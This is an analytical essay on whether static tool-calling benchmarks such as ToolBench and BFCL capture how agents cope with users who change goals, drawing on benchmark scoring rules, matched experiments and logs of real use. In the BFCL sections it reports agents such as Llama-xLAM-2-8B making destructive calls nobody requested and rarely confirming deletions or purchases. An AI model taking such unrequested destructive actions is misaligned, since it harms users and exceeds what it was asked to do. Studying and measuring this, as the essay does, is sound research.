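# Why static tool-calling benchmarks miss how well agents cope with changing user goals

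## Tool calling, fixed tasks and the claim to be tested

Tool calling lets a large language model use outside software. The model writes a structured call, and a program runs it and returns the result as text. An agent is a language model that does this over several steps, calling tools, reading their outputs and talking to a user. Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Two well-known tool-calling benchmarks are ToolBench, which draws on more than 16,000 web interfaces, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In their basic form, both give the model a request written in advance and score its calls or its result.

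Critics doubt that we can learn much from such scores about agents whose users change their minds. Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, object that most benchmarks assume a user's goals stay the same for a whole conversation, while real customers change priorities and add constraints partway through. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, add that most benchmarks also fix the tools' environment and the expected outcome beforehand. Each group was introducing a rival benchmark, so it had some interest in finding fault with the old ones, though its criticism may still be right.

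### One tool call from request to reply

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a question about the weather in Paris as an example. The application sends the model the question and a list of functions the model may use. Each function has a schema, a machine-readable description of the function's name, purpose and arguments. The schema for `get_weather` might require a location and allow only Celsius or Fahrenheit as units.

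If the model needs the function, it responds with a tool call containing the function name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris". The application, not the model, runs the function. It sends back the output, such as a temperature of 25 and the unit C, with an identifier that links the output to the call. The model then replies to the user or makes another call.

Longer tasks repeat this loop, and their length can be counted in turns or steps. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a paper on grading agents, defines a turn as everything from a user's message to the agent's next message to the user, and a step as a tool call and its output within that turn. It calls a task multi-turn if it has at least two turns. A task can therefore take many steps even if the user sends only one message. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) points out that this is the case in ToolBench, where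 the user gives one instruction and the agent carries out a chain of tool calls with no further messages from the user.

### A return that becomes an exchange

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's agent, and the conversation runs like this:

1. The customer asks to return a desk lamp and gives an email address.
2. The agent looks up the address, and the tool returns an error: no such user. The agent asks for a name and postcode, tries again and finds the order.
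3. Before the agent has filed the return, the customer decides to exchange the lamp for a dimmable one instead.
4. The customer adds a limit: the new lamp has to arrive by Friday.
5. The agent reports that Saturday is the earliest date, and the customer drops the limit.
6. The agent files the exchange and confirms it.

The shop's database should now hold one exchange, no return and no delivery limit. The episode is invented, but its parts closely resemble events in recorded runs. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for building training conversations for agents, reproduces a retail case in which an email lookup fails. The agent successfully uses a name and ZIP code instead, then cancels two orders and changes a third.

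A static benchmark would probably reduce the lamp episode to one message, "Please exchange the desk lamp in this order for the dimmable model." The benchmark fixes the message, the tools and the correct result before any model starts, and none of them changes in response to what the model does. The correct result here is a single exchange with the right item numbers. Producing it takes skill, since the model has to choose the right function and fill in its arguments.

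The fixed task leaves out nearly everything that made the conversation awkward, including the abandoned return and the delivery limit that came and went. It includes the failed lookup only if whoever wrote the task built a failure into the tools. The grading can lose information as well. End success, a pass-or-fail grade of the final answer or database, gives the same mark to an agent that adapted at once and one that made the customer repeat the request four times.

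### Disclosure, change and distraction

A later message can matter in quite different ways, and the literature uses overlapping names for them. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, offer the most exact definitions. They describe the user's intent at turn *t* by a function *f*, which is the thing the user wants done, a set of arguments *C* with their values, and the subset of *C* that the user has revealed so far. (A fourth element is the answer that would satisfy the request.)

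In gradual disclosure, *f* and *C* stay the same and only the revealed subset grows, as when the customer supplies a postcode. In a revision, the user changes the value of an argument already revealed, such as the colour of the lamp. In a function switch, *f* changes while some arguments carry over, as when the return becomes an exchange of the same item from the same order. Revisions and function switches are both goal changes, because something the user said earlier no longer holds.

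Withdrawing the Friday limit is also a goal change, but these formulas don't cover it because Tack and colleagues require a revision to leave the number of revealed arguments unchanged. Other taxonomies cover withdrawals. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists retraction alongside addition and revision, and *TRIP-Bench* (2026) has a category for deleting an instruction or rolling back to an earlier version.

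Additions are harder to classify. A message saying that the customer needs the lamp by Friday is disclosure if they needed it by then all along, and a goal change if the need arose during the chat. The agent reads the same words either way, but it could have learned of the deadline earlier by asking only if the customer already had it in mind. Zou and colleagues define an addition as a follow-up to a "basic or incomplete" request, so many of their cases could count as disclosure. The opening requests in *ToolTurns* lead to clearer cases of disclosure. One user asks when the "big game" is and gives the details (NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers, October) only when the agent asks.

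Distraction leaves the graded goal unchanged, as when the lamp customer asks in passing whether the shop sells light bulbs. RUT-Bench, the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, has a category named "goal switching", but it tests distraction, because it adds unrelated side goals to an unchanged task. Five proprietary models averaged 42.9% success on the plain versions of the tasks, 39.3% with side goals inserted and 23.5% with details missing. The small drop with side goals therefore does not show that models cope with changed goals.

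### Before and after the agent has acted

The lamp customer switched to an exchange while the agent had only read records, so the switch cost nothing. It would have been different a minute later. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them:

- Reading a file or querying a database changes nothing in the world.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse, as deleting a file undoes creating it.
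- A compensable action has no exact inverse but allows a repair, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- An irreversible action, such as a settled payment, allows no acceptable repair.

These definitions imply almost directly that even the best agent incurs some loss when a goal change conflicts with a compensable action, and that no agent can fully satisfy a goal change that conflicts with an irreversible one.

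Hu and colleagues describe the reverse of the lamp case. In one retail run, an agent submitted an exchange before the customer asked for a return, and the order's new status blocked the return. In another agent's run on the same task, the customer changed the request before anything had gone through, and the return succeeded. Because the two conversations developed separately, they illustrate the danger but don't establish which agent was better.

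If a benchmark scores an agent against the customer's final wish, the agent can fail for promptly doing what the customer first asked. That is fair only if the agent should have asked for confirmation first.

The tools don't necessarily catch an outdated request either. Hu and colleagues construct a case in which a customer considers exchanging a bottle and a lamp but finally confirms only the lamp. The shop's software accepts the two-item exchange as well as the lamp-only one, so a call can fit its schema and still serve a goal that the customer has given up.

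### Scripted users, simulated users and matched comparisons

To test any of this, a researcher needs a stand-in for the customer. The simplest is a scripted user, whose messages the researcher writes in advance and delivers in order, whatever the agent says. Every model gets the same messages, which makes models easy to compare, but the script may not fit what has happened in the conversation. In a BFCL travel task that Hu and colleagues reproduce, an agent fails to find a fare and never books the flight. The customer's next messages ask for the invoice and then for customer support, as if the flight had been booked.

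A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the customer and reply turn by turn. It can withhold a detail until the agent asks, and it can react to a mistake. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests, made this method common. But simulated users make mistakes too. Gholami and colleagues ran an automatic check on 1,272 draft messages from their simulated user, and 536 were rewritten as a result. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) used a model to check in every dialogue whether the simulated user had passed on everything the agent needed. Without such a check, a failure caused by missing information from the simulated user looks like the agent's fault.

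A low score on a new test may only mean that the new tasks are harder, whoever plays the customer. A matched comparison addresses this by running the same task with the same grader in two conditions that differ in the feature under study. Tack and colleagues take a task from an existing benchmark and write a plausible false start for it, with the user making the original request in the last message. The original grader then works for both versions.

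Zou and colleagues also match their runs, but their baseline agent never receives the update and is still graded against the final goal. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91 of 165 tasks when it received an added requirement midway and 22 when it did not. The gap shows that the requirement mattered, but a critic of static scores needs to know whether the model would have done better with the full request at the start, which this comparison cannot show.

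### Three versions of the claim

"Static benchmarks miss how agents cope with changing goals" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

The *level claim* is that static scores overestimate how well agents do when goals change. Matched comparisons with no drop would count against it. Tack and colleagues found evidence for and against it. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76.0% on 50 software repairs. A consistent pattern of unchanged scores would refute the claim, but one such result on 50 tasks does not.

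The *ranking claim* is that static scores put models in the wrong order. It could be false even if the level claim is true, because a uniform drop of 20 points would leave the order intact, and people could still use the old table to choose between models. If the order stayed the same, within sampling error, when only the users changed and the measure did not, that would be evidence against the claim. Small changes in order prove little. On the plain tasks of RUT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 44.87%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and of GPT-5.4 at 44.02%, but GPT-5.4 came first over all user types. With 234 plain tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to two tasks. Changing the measure can also change the order. Gholami and colleagues found that task success and a score for dialogue quality ranked models very differently on the same benchmark.

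The *diagnosis claim* is that static scores don't show why agents fail. Rana and colleagues direct it at pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. (The more lenient pass@k is the chance that at least one does. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, with independent attempts and k = 3, pass^k is about 34% and pass@k about 97%.) Neither number distinguishes an agent that adapts immediately to a goal change from one that takes ten turns to adapt. Rana and colleagues therefore count the turns the agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, to call a relevant tool and to achieve the result. If the goal changes at turn 10 and these events follow at turns 12, 13 and 15, the agent scores 2, 3 and 5.

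The diagnosis claim would be weaker if developers learned nothing new from such measures, or if they could already find the same faults in the logs of static tests. The claim is also partly a criticism of grading, since a static test can record more than pass or fail, while a test with a responsive simulated customer can still base its score solely on the final state of the database.

No single kind of evidence can settle all three claims. A benchmark's scoring rules show what it cannot measure, but not how much that matters in practice. Records of real conversations can show how often people change their requests, but they seldom include a correct answer to grade the agent against. Matched experiments can isolate the effect of a change, although researchers devise the changes and often use a scripted user who never reacts. Simulated customers do react, but their errors can affect the agent's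 score. Experiments on failing or altered tools are relevant to the lookup in the lamp episode, but they don't show what happens when the customer's goals change. Real people change their minds most authentically, but matched comparisons are hardest to make with them because no two people hold the same conversation.

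## What the scoring rules of ToolBench and BFCL record

ToolBench and BFCL both fix the user's messages in advance. But ToolBench has no fixed target, and BFCL's original tests grade the call without checking its result. The benchmarks' papers and code therefore only partly support the common description of both as tests with a fixed target and a pass-or-fail grade for the end result.

### Where ToolBench's requests come from

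In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench from RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs, which let one program call another over the web. They found 53,190 APIs and kept 16,464, discarding those that returned errors, took too long or sent back low-quality output.

Qin and colleagues chose the tools first and then generated requests for them, the reverse of how someone would normally write a test. They sampled a few APIs, gave ChatGPT the documentation and three examples by human experts, and had it invent requests that would use those APIs. For requests that need several tools, they drew two to five tools from the same RapidAPI category or collection, because tools drawn at random seldom fit into one natural request. The combinations can still be odd. In one example from the prompt, a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe asks for cat facts, NBA news and a hotel for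 the birthday party. The method produced nearly 200,000 requests, each with a list of relevant APIs.

The prompt also required each request to include every input that the APIs need. ChatGPT had to make up an exact road instead of writing "an address", and a company name instead of writing "my company". A ToolBench user therefore knows exactly what they want and says all of it in one message, so they never reveal details gradually or change their goal.

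### Pass rate and win rate

Qin and colleagues thought it infeasible to write one correct solution for each request, because API outputs change over time and a request may have endless valid solutions. Instead, they used ChatGPT as a judge in a grading system called ToolEval.

An agent ends its run by calling one of two special functions, "Finish with Final Answer" or "Finish by Giving Up". The judge decides whether the request was solvable with the tools provided, and then applies rules that come down to this:

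- On a solvable request, a final answer that completely resolves it passes.
- The agent also passes if it tried all the APIs, got nothing useful back and gave up or said so.
- Giving up after only a few calls, or after an API returned useful information, fails.
- On an unsolvable request, refusing or giving up passes, and making up an answer fails.

ChatGPT judges each run at least four times and the majority decides. The pass rate is the share of runs that pass.

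ToolBench's win rate is based on comparing two runs on the same request. A run that passed beats one that failed. If both passed or both failed, the judge looks at how complete and accurate the final answers are, how well each agent explains a failure, how many milestones it reached and how many potentially useful APIs it tried. If two agents used the same number of APIs, the one that repeated fewer calls does better.

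"End success only" is a poor description of ToolEval, because its scoring takes some account of the path as well as the result. An agent can even earn a pass for persisting with tools that don't work.

The judge is the weak point in ToolBench's scoring. Qin and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions and 80.3% of comparisons, though human experts often disagreed with each other about which path was better. According to *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), the rules changed in the second version of ToolBench, where the judge first checks whether the agent succeeded, and checks whether the request was solvable only if the agent did not. The same paper found that pass rates depended heavily on which version of GPT did the judging, so a ToolBench score means little unless the judge's name and version are reported with it.

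### StableToolBench and the APIs that stopped working

ToolBench's tools did not stay fixed. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 44.4% of calls succeeded when its team tested ToolBench's APIs. Most of the other calls reached an API that was no longer available, and some failed authorisation. Methods from the original ToolBench paper also scored lower when retested.

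Guo and colleagues then tested the judge by running ChatGPT on the same 200 requests, three times with each of two methods: chain of thought, which works through a task step by step, and tree search, which can back up and try another route. The judge marked about as many answers solved with chain of thought (16 to 20) as with tree search (17 to 22), but the pass rates were 31.5–37.5% with chain of thought and 46.5–55.0% with tree search. The judge had labeled more requests unsolvable in the tree-search runs (54 to 68, against 23 to 40), and an unsolvable request counted as a pass whatever the agent answered. Most of tree search's apparent advantage therefore came from the judge labeling the same requests differently.

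StableToolBench, the repaired version, has three main changes:

- A server looks for a stored response to each call. If it has none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo reads the API's documentation and up to five real calls and writes a plausible response.
- Three models vote on which requests are solvable, once and for all, which leaves 765 of the 1,100 test requests.
- GPT-4 Turbo replaces ChatGPT as the judge. Against human labels, it was right about 74% of answers and 78% of comparisons, where ChatGPT had managed 68% and 56%.

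After these repairs, ChatGPT still scored higher with tree search than without it, at 63.0% against 46.6%. But the order of the two models using tree search reversed. GPT-4 had led ChatGPT by 71.1% to 64.8% in the original paper, and now it trailed by 58.5% to 63.0%. It is unclear whether the new tools, requests or judge caused the reversal, but it shows that a ranking may depend largely on the test setup rather than the models.

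To test the new server, Guo and colleagues disabled up to half of the working tools, so that each disabled tool returned only a message saying it had no useful information. Performance fell considerably without the server, but when the server replaced the missing responses with simulated ones, performance stayed within its normal range of variation, even with half the tools disabled.

This suits comparisons between one year's model and the next year's, but it treats a real difficulty of working with live software as noise and removes it. The agent no longer has to notice that a tool is down, try something else or tell the user. The run without the server doesn't measure those skills well either, since a disabled tool may leave no way to finish the task. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) continued in the same direction in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, training models to imitate more than 7,000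 real APIs.

The original ToolBench was therefore static only in its user messages. StableToolBench made repairs for good reasons, but they brought the benchmark closer to fully static.

### BFCL's single-turn tests

BFCL began with abstract syntax tree evaluation, a method that needs neither a judge nor a working API (Patil, Mao and colleagues, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, 2025). A program parses the model's call into the function's name and the name and value of each argument, then compares these with values that the test's author has listed as acceptable.

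EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a documentation page for a program that runs benchmarks, reproduces a simple case in which the user wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The accepted values are 10 for the base, 5 for the height, and "units" for the unit, which can also be left out.

- `base=10, height=5` is a match.
- `base=5, height=10` is a miss.

Both calls would return an area of 25. The checker never runs them, so it cannot detect that the second call would have given the user the right number.

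The other categories make the choice harder. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), "Multiple" tests provide several functions and require one call, "Parallel" tests require several calls, and "Parallel-Multiple" tests combine the two. The calls are always independent, so the model never has to use the output of one call in the next.

BFCL's matcher rejects some calls that it should accept. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) found that it penalises a model for listing items in a different order when order doesn't matter, for leaving out an argument whose default value is correct, and for harmless differences in capitals or punctuation. They applied their own, more tolerant matcher to GPT-5.3-chat's answers to 2,351 single-turn items. It accepted 67 calls that BFCL's matcher had rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's had accepted,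 which raised the model's score from 84.1% to 86.7%. The error on BFCL's own items was modest, but BFCL's matcher did far worse on data from elsewhere.

Two other kinds of single-turn test go beyond matching. Executable tests run the model's call to see whether it works, according to EvalScope. Relevance tests check that the model doesn't call a function unrelated to the request. Berkeley's Gorilla project widened the range of requests in the second version of BFCL, released in August 2024. Salesforce describes this version as a community effort with thousands of APIs and prompts from hobbyists and companies. These requests may well resemble real ones more closely, but each still arrives as a single message.

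### BFCL's scripted conversations

Version 3 of BFCL, from September 2024, added 200 conversations, each in four variants, that use eight simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes how the checker works, based on its code. BFCL delivers a user message and lets the model call tools until it responds without a call. It then delivers the next message, whatever the model has said.

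For each turn, the author of the test has written reference calls that solve it. The checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if two things hold:

1. The visible state of the services is the same in both copies.
2. Every result that the reference calls returned also appears somewhere among the results that the model has received so far, in any order.

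A turn also fails if the reference includes a call and the model makes none. Agarwal and colleagues note that a conversation passes only if every turn passes. An agent can therefore make a mistake and fix it within the same turn without failing, but if it fixes the mistake a turn later, the conversation still fails.

This is stricter than grading only the final state, but very lenient in other respects. The checker doesn't penalize extra calls as long as the resulting state is correct, so an agent can read the same inbox four times, or delete a file and recreate it. It also doesn't evaluate what the agent tells the user.

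The scripted user causes a more serious problem, because an agent that stops to ask "Shall I cancel this flight?" gets no answer and fails the turn. In the base variant, 322 of the 734 turns have reference calls that Kovalenko and Redchych class as destructive, such as those that delete something, contact other people or spend money, and the agent doesn't confirm first in any of them.

Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a version of BFCL in which the user can answer according to fixed rules. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. In the 101 conversations where the user answered at least once, it passed 29, compared with 11 of the same conversations under the normal rules. Most of the other models gained little or nothing, some because they never asked and others because they didn't act on the answer. The models also mostly asked for clarification rather than confirmation. Of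 the 712 conversations that need a destructive call, Haiku completed only 6 with every such call confirmed. So BFCL's silent user lowers some models' scores, but the benchmark doesn't miss much careful behaviour as a result.

Two of the four variants test something close to gradual disclosure. In the missing-parameter variant, a user message lacks a detail that the agent needs, and the next message supplies it. In the missing-function variant, the agent lacks a tool and receives it later. In both, the agent should make no call until it has the missing detail or tool, but models often fail to wait. With a function missing, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model, made 104 destructive calls that were not in the reference.

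The checker doesn't read the agent's messages, and the missing detail arrives whatever the agent replies, so an agent that asks a precise question gets the same mark as one that says "I can't help with that."

None of BFCL's four variants specifically tests goal changes. The fourth, long context, adds length. Some reference calls cancel orders or flights, so a few scripts may well include a user who reverses an earlier decision. BFCL has no separate category for such turns, so the score wouldn't show them.

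### Web search, memory and format in version 4

Version 4 keeps these tests and adds three more kinds, which EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists as web search, memory and format sensitivity. The old and new tests together make up 22 sets of tasks. The web search questions take several steps to answer. In one, the agent must find how many games an American football team won in 2024, given only that the team is from the birthplace of that year's Super Bowl halftime performer. The accepted answers are "7" and "seven". The common description of BFCL does fit these questions, because they have a fixed target and the test grades the final answer.

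The memory tests require the agent to store information and retrieve it. An agent needs to do this when a user's goals change, since it has to remember which order the user was talking about. It also has to recognize which remembered information no longer holds, which storing and retrieving alone don't require. The format tests measure whether a model can handle different ways of writing out tools and calls.

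Gorilla's announcement of BFCL version 4 includes "error recovery" among the things it tests. The wording doesn't establish whether the benchmark deliberately injects request errors, such as a page that fails to load, or whether agents only recover from failures that ordinarily occur on the web. In either case, a correct answer of "7" gets the same score whether the agent met five errors on the way or none. Other researchers have since added faults to BFCL tasks on purpose.

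### BFCL scores in late 2026

Strong models now do fairly well on single-turn tests, as GPT-5.3-chat's 84.1% suggests, but the multi-turn conversations are harder. In November 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych published results for 13 models on the four multi-turn variants. They also rescored the same runs under a stricter rule that fails a conversation if the agent makes a destructive call that isn't in the reference or repeats a change that should happen only once. The table gives averages over the four variants for five of the models.

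| Model | Official score | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the official score, but Sonnet leads under the stricter rule, which counts unrequested deletions and purchases against a model. The two rules still rank the 11 open models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order). No user changed a goal in any of these runs, so the results don't show whether goal changes would reorder the models.

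Kovalenko and Redchych had $100 to spend on commercial models, which wasn't enough to test Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1. Their results therefore don't show how close the strongest models are to a full score.

An agent that scores 65% on BFCL may also have served the user well in some of the other 35% of conversations. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review MiniMax-M2.7's runs on 200 BFCL tasks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40. Some of the disputed failures were due to punctuation or to differences in the state unrelated to the request. In others, BFCL had stopped the conversation before the agent could correct itself. The 20% disagreement rate is a rough figure, because the researchers were presenting their own benchmark and audited BFCL with a single model, but it is still large enough to outweigh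 a lead of a few points.

### The lamp episode under each rule

In the earlier example, a customer asked to return a lamp, switched to an exchange, and set a Friday deadline and then dropped it. ToolBench and BFCL would each turn this conversation into something different.

ToolBench would put the request in one message, including the order number, postcode and name of the new model. The judge would see whether the agent's first lookup failed, which could slightly affect the win rate because it takes account of how many APIs the agent tried. If the shop's customer database were offline, StableToolBench would probably have GPT-4 Turbo make up a plausible customer record, and the agent would never learn about the outage.

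BFCL's single-turn tests would keep only the exchange request and its one correct call. They couldn't include the lookup, because the exchange depends on the lookup's result and these tests contain only independent calls. A relevance test would come closer to the real episode. It could offer the agent only an unrelated function, such as one for tracking parcels, and check that the agent doesn't use it.

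BFCL's multi-turn format could represent most of the conversation, but the timing would be a problem. The customer changed their mind before the agent had filed the return. BFCL sends the next message only when the model stops making calls, and a quick agent would file the return as soon as it found the order. Whoever writes the test would have to decide in advance whether that was right. If the reference solution includes filing the return, an agent that pauses to confirm fails the turn, even though pausing would have saved the customer trouble. If the solution omits it, an agent that promptly does what the customer asked fails.

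| Event | ToolEval's pass rate | BFCL, single turn | BFCL, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lookup fails, second works | No effect if the final answer resolves the request | Cannot occur | No effect within one turn |
| Return becomes an exchange | Not in the request | Not in the request | Counts only if the script includes it |
| Customer sets and drops the Friday limit | Not in the request | Not in the request | No effect unless a tool stores the limit |
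| Agent says Saturday is the earliest date | The judge may take it into account | Not graded | Not graded |
| Agent asks before filing | The user cannot answer | Counts as a missing call | Fails the turn if the reference files something |
| Customer has to repeat the request | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | Cannot occur, because the script sets the messages |

The last row is perhaps the most important for the critics' case. A slow or confused agent makes a real customer send extra messages, and Rana and colleagues measure that delay. A test with a scripted user cannot record it.

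These gaps support the diagnosis claim, at least for the published score, but the logs contain more information. When Kovalenko and Redchych replayed logged BFCL runs, they could distinguish between models that used a destructive function in place of a missing one, models that kept repeating the same calls, and models that made no call. One of these models, Phi-4-mini, had scored 0% on every variant because BFCL's software found no valid call in its output. A developer who reads the logs of a static test can therefore find many faults without building a new benchmark. The logs can't show how an agent would have handled a change in the user's goals, because no user in the test made one.

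The level claim is another matter, because a perfectly good agent would leave the same gaps in the table.

### The case for static tests

Static tests are cheap to run. Kovalenko and Redchych spent $2.75 on a full run of Claude Haiku 5.5 on BFCL's 800 conversations, which took 8,696 requests. They estimate that the same run would cost $193 with Claude Fable 5.1, which is affordable for a company deciding which model to build on. Using a second model to simulate the customer would add its fees to every conversation, and using a third as a judge would add more.

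The grading is also repeatable. *Notation Matters* (2026), which tests different formats for describing tools, calls BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because the matcher avoids the cost and variance of a model judge. That variance can be large. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark in which a model writes new grading criteria each time and then applies them, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of the spread comes from the agent, whose behavior also varies between runs, but the 18.9-point gap is larger than many differences between models on a leaderboard.

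BFCL has this problem too, because the model's output can vary even when the checker is fixed. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran the same open model twice under conditions that turned out to make no difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 verdicts changed. A consistent checker can also be wrong, as it was on some of the 40 disputed verdicts. But anyone can rerun a fixed checker on the same log, get the same verdict and see exactly which comparison failed.

 

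Static tests also isolate errors that can do real damage. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to buy 150 shares at the market price. If the agent writes "Sell" instead of "Buy", it does the opposite of what the user wanted, and an extra zero makes the order ten times too large. An agent that makes such mistakes will also make them with users who change their goals. When the mistake appears in a single-turn test, a developer knows that the argument was at fault, not the agent's memory of the conversation or a simulated customer's unclear reply.

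Fixed items are also useful to critics, because their known answers and working graders make matched comparisons possible. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025) reworded the requests in BFCL's single-turn items and added similar tools. Other researchers have turned BFCL items into conversations in which the user's request changes.

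## Records of real use: how often people's requests change

In logs of real conversations, people very often send follow-ups that alter the work in some way. It is much less clear how often their goals have changed, because researchers rarely count that separately. How often goals change matters because a benchmark can reasonably leave out things that rarely happen. If nearly all users state a complete request and stick to it, then ToolBench and BFCL test the normal case.

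### Chatbot conversations

Before building RUT-Bench, Yang and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of about a million logged ChatGPT conversations. They drew 1,000 English conversations at random from those that used GPT-4 or a newer model, and had GPT-5.4 sort them into seven classes, one for ideal user behaviour and six for departures from it. GPT-5.4 classed 22.6% of the conversations as departures. The most common departure was a request that lacked necessary details, followed by requests buried in irrelevant information and requests that mentioned nonexistent options. Users switched goals mainly in the later turns of long conversations.

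Yang and colleagues give no separate figure for goal switching, but they found three other departures more common, so it can account for at most a quarter of the labels. If each of the 226 conversations had one label, that is at most 56 conversations, or 5.6% of the sample. The labelling prompt allowed up to two labels per conversation, which would raise the maximum to 11.3%, though the true share could be far lower.

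The figure could also be wrong, since Yang and colleagues report no human check of the labels. They told the model to leave out a label when the evidence was weak, so the figure probably misses some cases. It may also include distractions, as RUT-Bench's "goal switching" category does.

Conversation length probably matters more than any of this. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median WildChat conversation has two messages, one from the user and one reply, and that more than 60% are this short. A user who sends only one message has no chance to change the request. If the sample of 1,000 had the same mix, 5.6% of all conversations would be 14% of those in which a change was possible.

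Counting messages instead of conversations avoids this problem but creates another. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies user messages from WildChat's longer conversations. Jin and colleagues did something similar with conversations they collected from 1,058 people recruited online. Each person chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 models.

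| Type of user message | WildChat | ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% | 25.2% |
| New request | 40.4% | 12.5% |
| Another attempt at an earlier request | 31.3% | 2.9% |
| Variation on an earlier request | No such category | 2.3% |
| Extension of an earlier request | No such category | 57.0% |
| Positive feedback | 1.3% | No such category |

Repeat attempts are about ten times as common in the first column as in the second. The people and models differed, but differences in the categories probably explain much of the gap. A message such as "make it shorter" could easily count as another attempt under one scheme and an extension under the other.

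Neither "new request" nor "extension" is a good measure of goal changes. The WildChat examples of new requests include a user who writes "hi" and then asks for a poem, and another who gets a translation and then asks for a second one, into Viennese. The second user has added a goal in a broad sense, but the model doesn't have to drop an outdated instruction, which is the hard part of the lamp episode.

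Unlike ordinary logs, ThoughtTrace includes users' own notes on why they sent each message. In one conversation, a user asks how to prepare for a trip, receives a standard checklist and then asks for a structured breakdown. From the transcript alone, this looks like a new wish. The notes show that the user was an inexperienced traveller going to a conference and found the checklist too generic, so at least part of the need was there from the start. Jin and colleagues found that even leading models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. A model labelling a log will therefore often have to guess whether the user changed goals or gradually disclosed an existing one.

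### Coding agents

WildChat is also a poor match for tool calling, because its users mostly wanted text. If someone rejects a poem and asks for a different one, the assistant has nothing to undo. Coding agents edit files and run commands, so they are closer to the agents that ToolBench and BFCL are meant to test.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who use coding agents on public projects and agreed to be logged. By September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent, users pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

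The presence of pushback in half of all turns doesn't show how often goals change, because "pushback" includes reports that something doesn't work. A developer who writes "the tests are failing" still wants the same thing as before. The narrower category of "correction" is also mixed, covering both "I said X not Y", where the agent made the mistake, and "actually, let's do X instead", where the user changed course.

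The pushback labels come from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that Baumann and colleagues chose largely for its low cost. On 100 prompts that humans had also labelled, the model chose the correct category out of four for 67 and correctly separated pushback from other messages for 79. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 94% of the decisions about whether a message was pushback. Baumann and colleagues also instructed the model to lean towards pushback in uncertain cases if the user wrote something like "undo" or "never mind".

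Another label in SWE-chat is closer to goal change. GPT-5.4 read a summary of each session and assigned the user a type. One type, the "mind changer", shifts the overall goal or reverses earlier instructions. For example, one user first wanted a command hidden and later wanted it removed entirely. Mind changers account for 4.6% of "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent writes more than 99% of the code that the developer keeps, and 8.0% of other sessions. Weighted by session counts, the overall share is about 6.6%.

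This figure is only a rough guide. It may be too low because the label describes the dominant pattern in a session, so a user who makes one real change among many technical corrections may count as an "expert nitpicker", the most common type. Labeling errors could instead make it too high. GPT-5.4 matched the human label in 69 of 100 sessions, and a small category can grow noticeably if even a few sessions from the large ones are wrongly put in it.

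Some agents make a tool call to signal that they have finished a plan and are ready to carry it out. This call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Many users evidently read the plan and redirect the agent before it touches the code, when a change wastes the least work. BFCL's scripted user can't interrupt in this way.

### Refining a request message by message

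Two studies of coding logs by Tang, Chen and colleagues help explain what this pushback consists of. The first, *Programming by Chat* (2026), covers 74,998 messages from 899 developers who used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two assistants built into programming editors. GPT-5 mini labelled the messages. As a check, two researchers labelled 400 of them by hand, and the model scored 0.80 against their labels on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

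Only 5.9% of messages asked for something entirely new. Another 24.8% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code, and 7.2% redirected the assistant because its code ran but wasn't what the developer had meant (a message could have more than one label). Tang and colleagues found that developers sent these follow-ups mainly because the assistant had strayed from the request or because the requirements had changed. Requirements changed when, for example, a developer asked to go back to an earlier software library, or had added a field to the server and needed the rest of the program to match. They don't estimate how many messages had each cause, so the 24.8% can't be read as the rate of goal changes.

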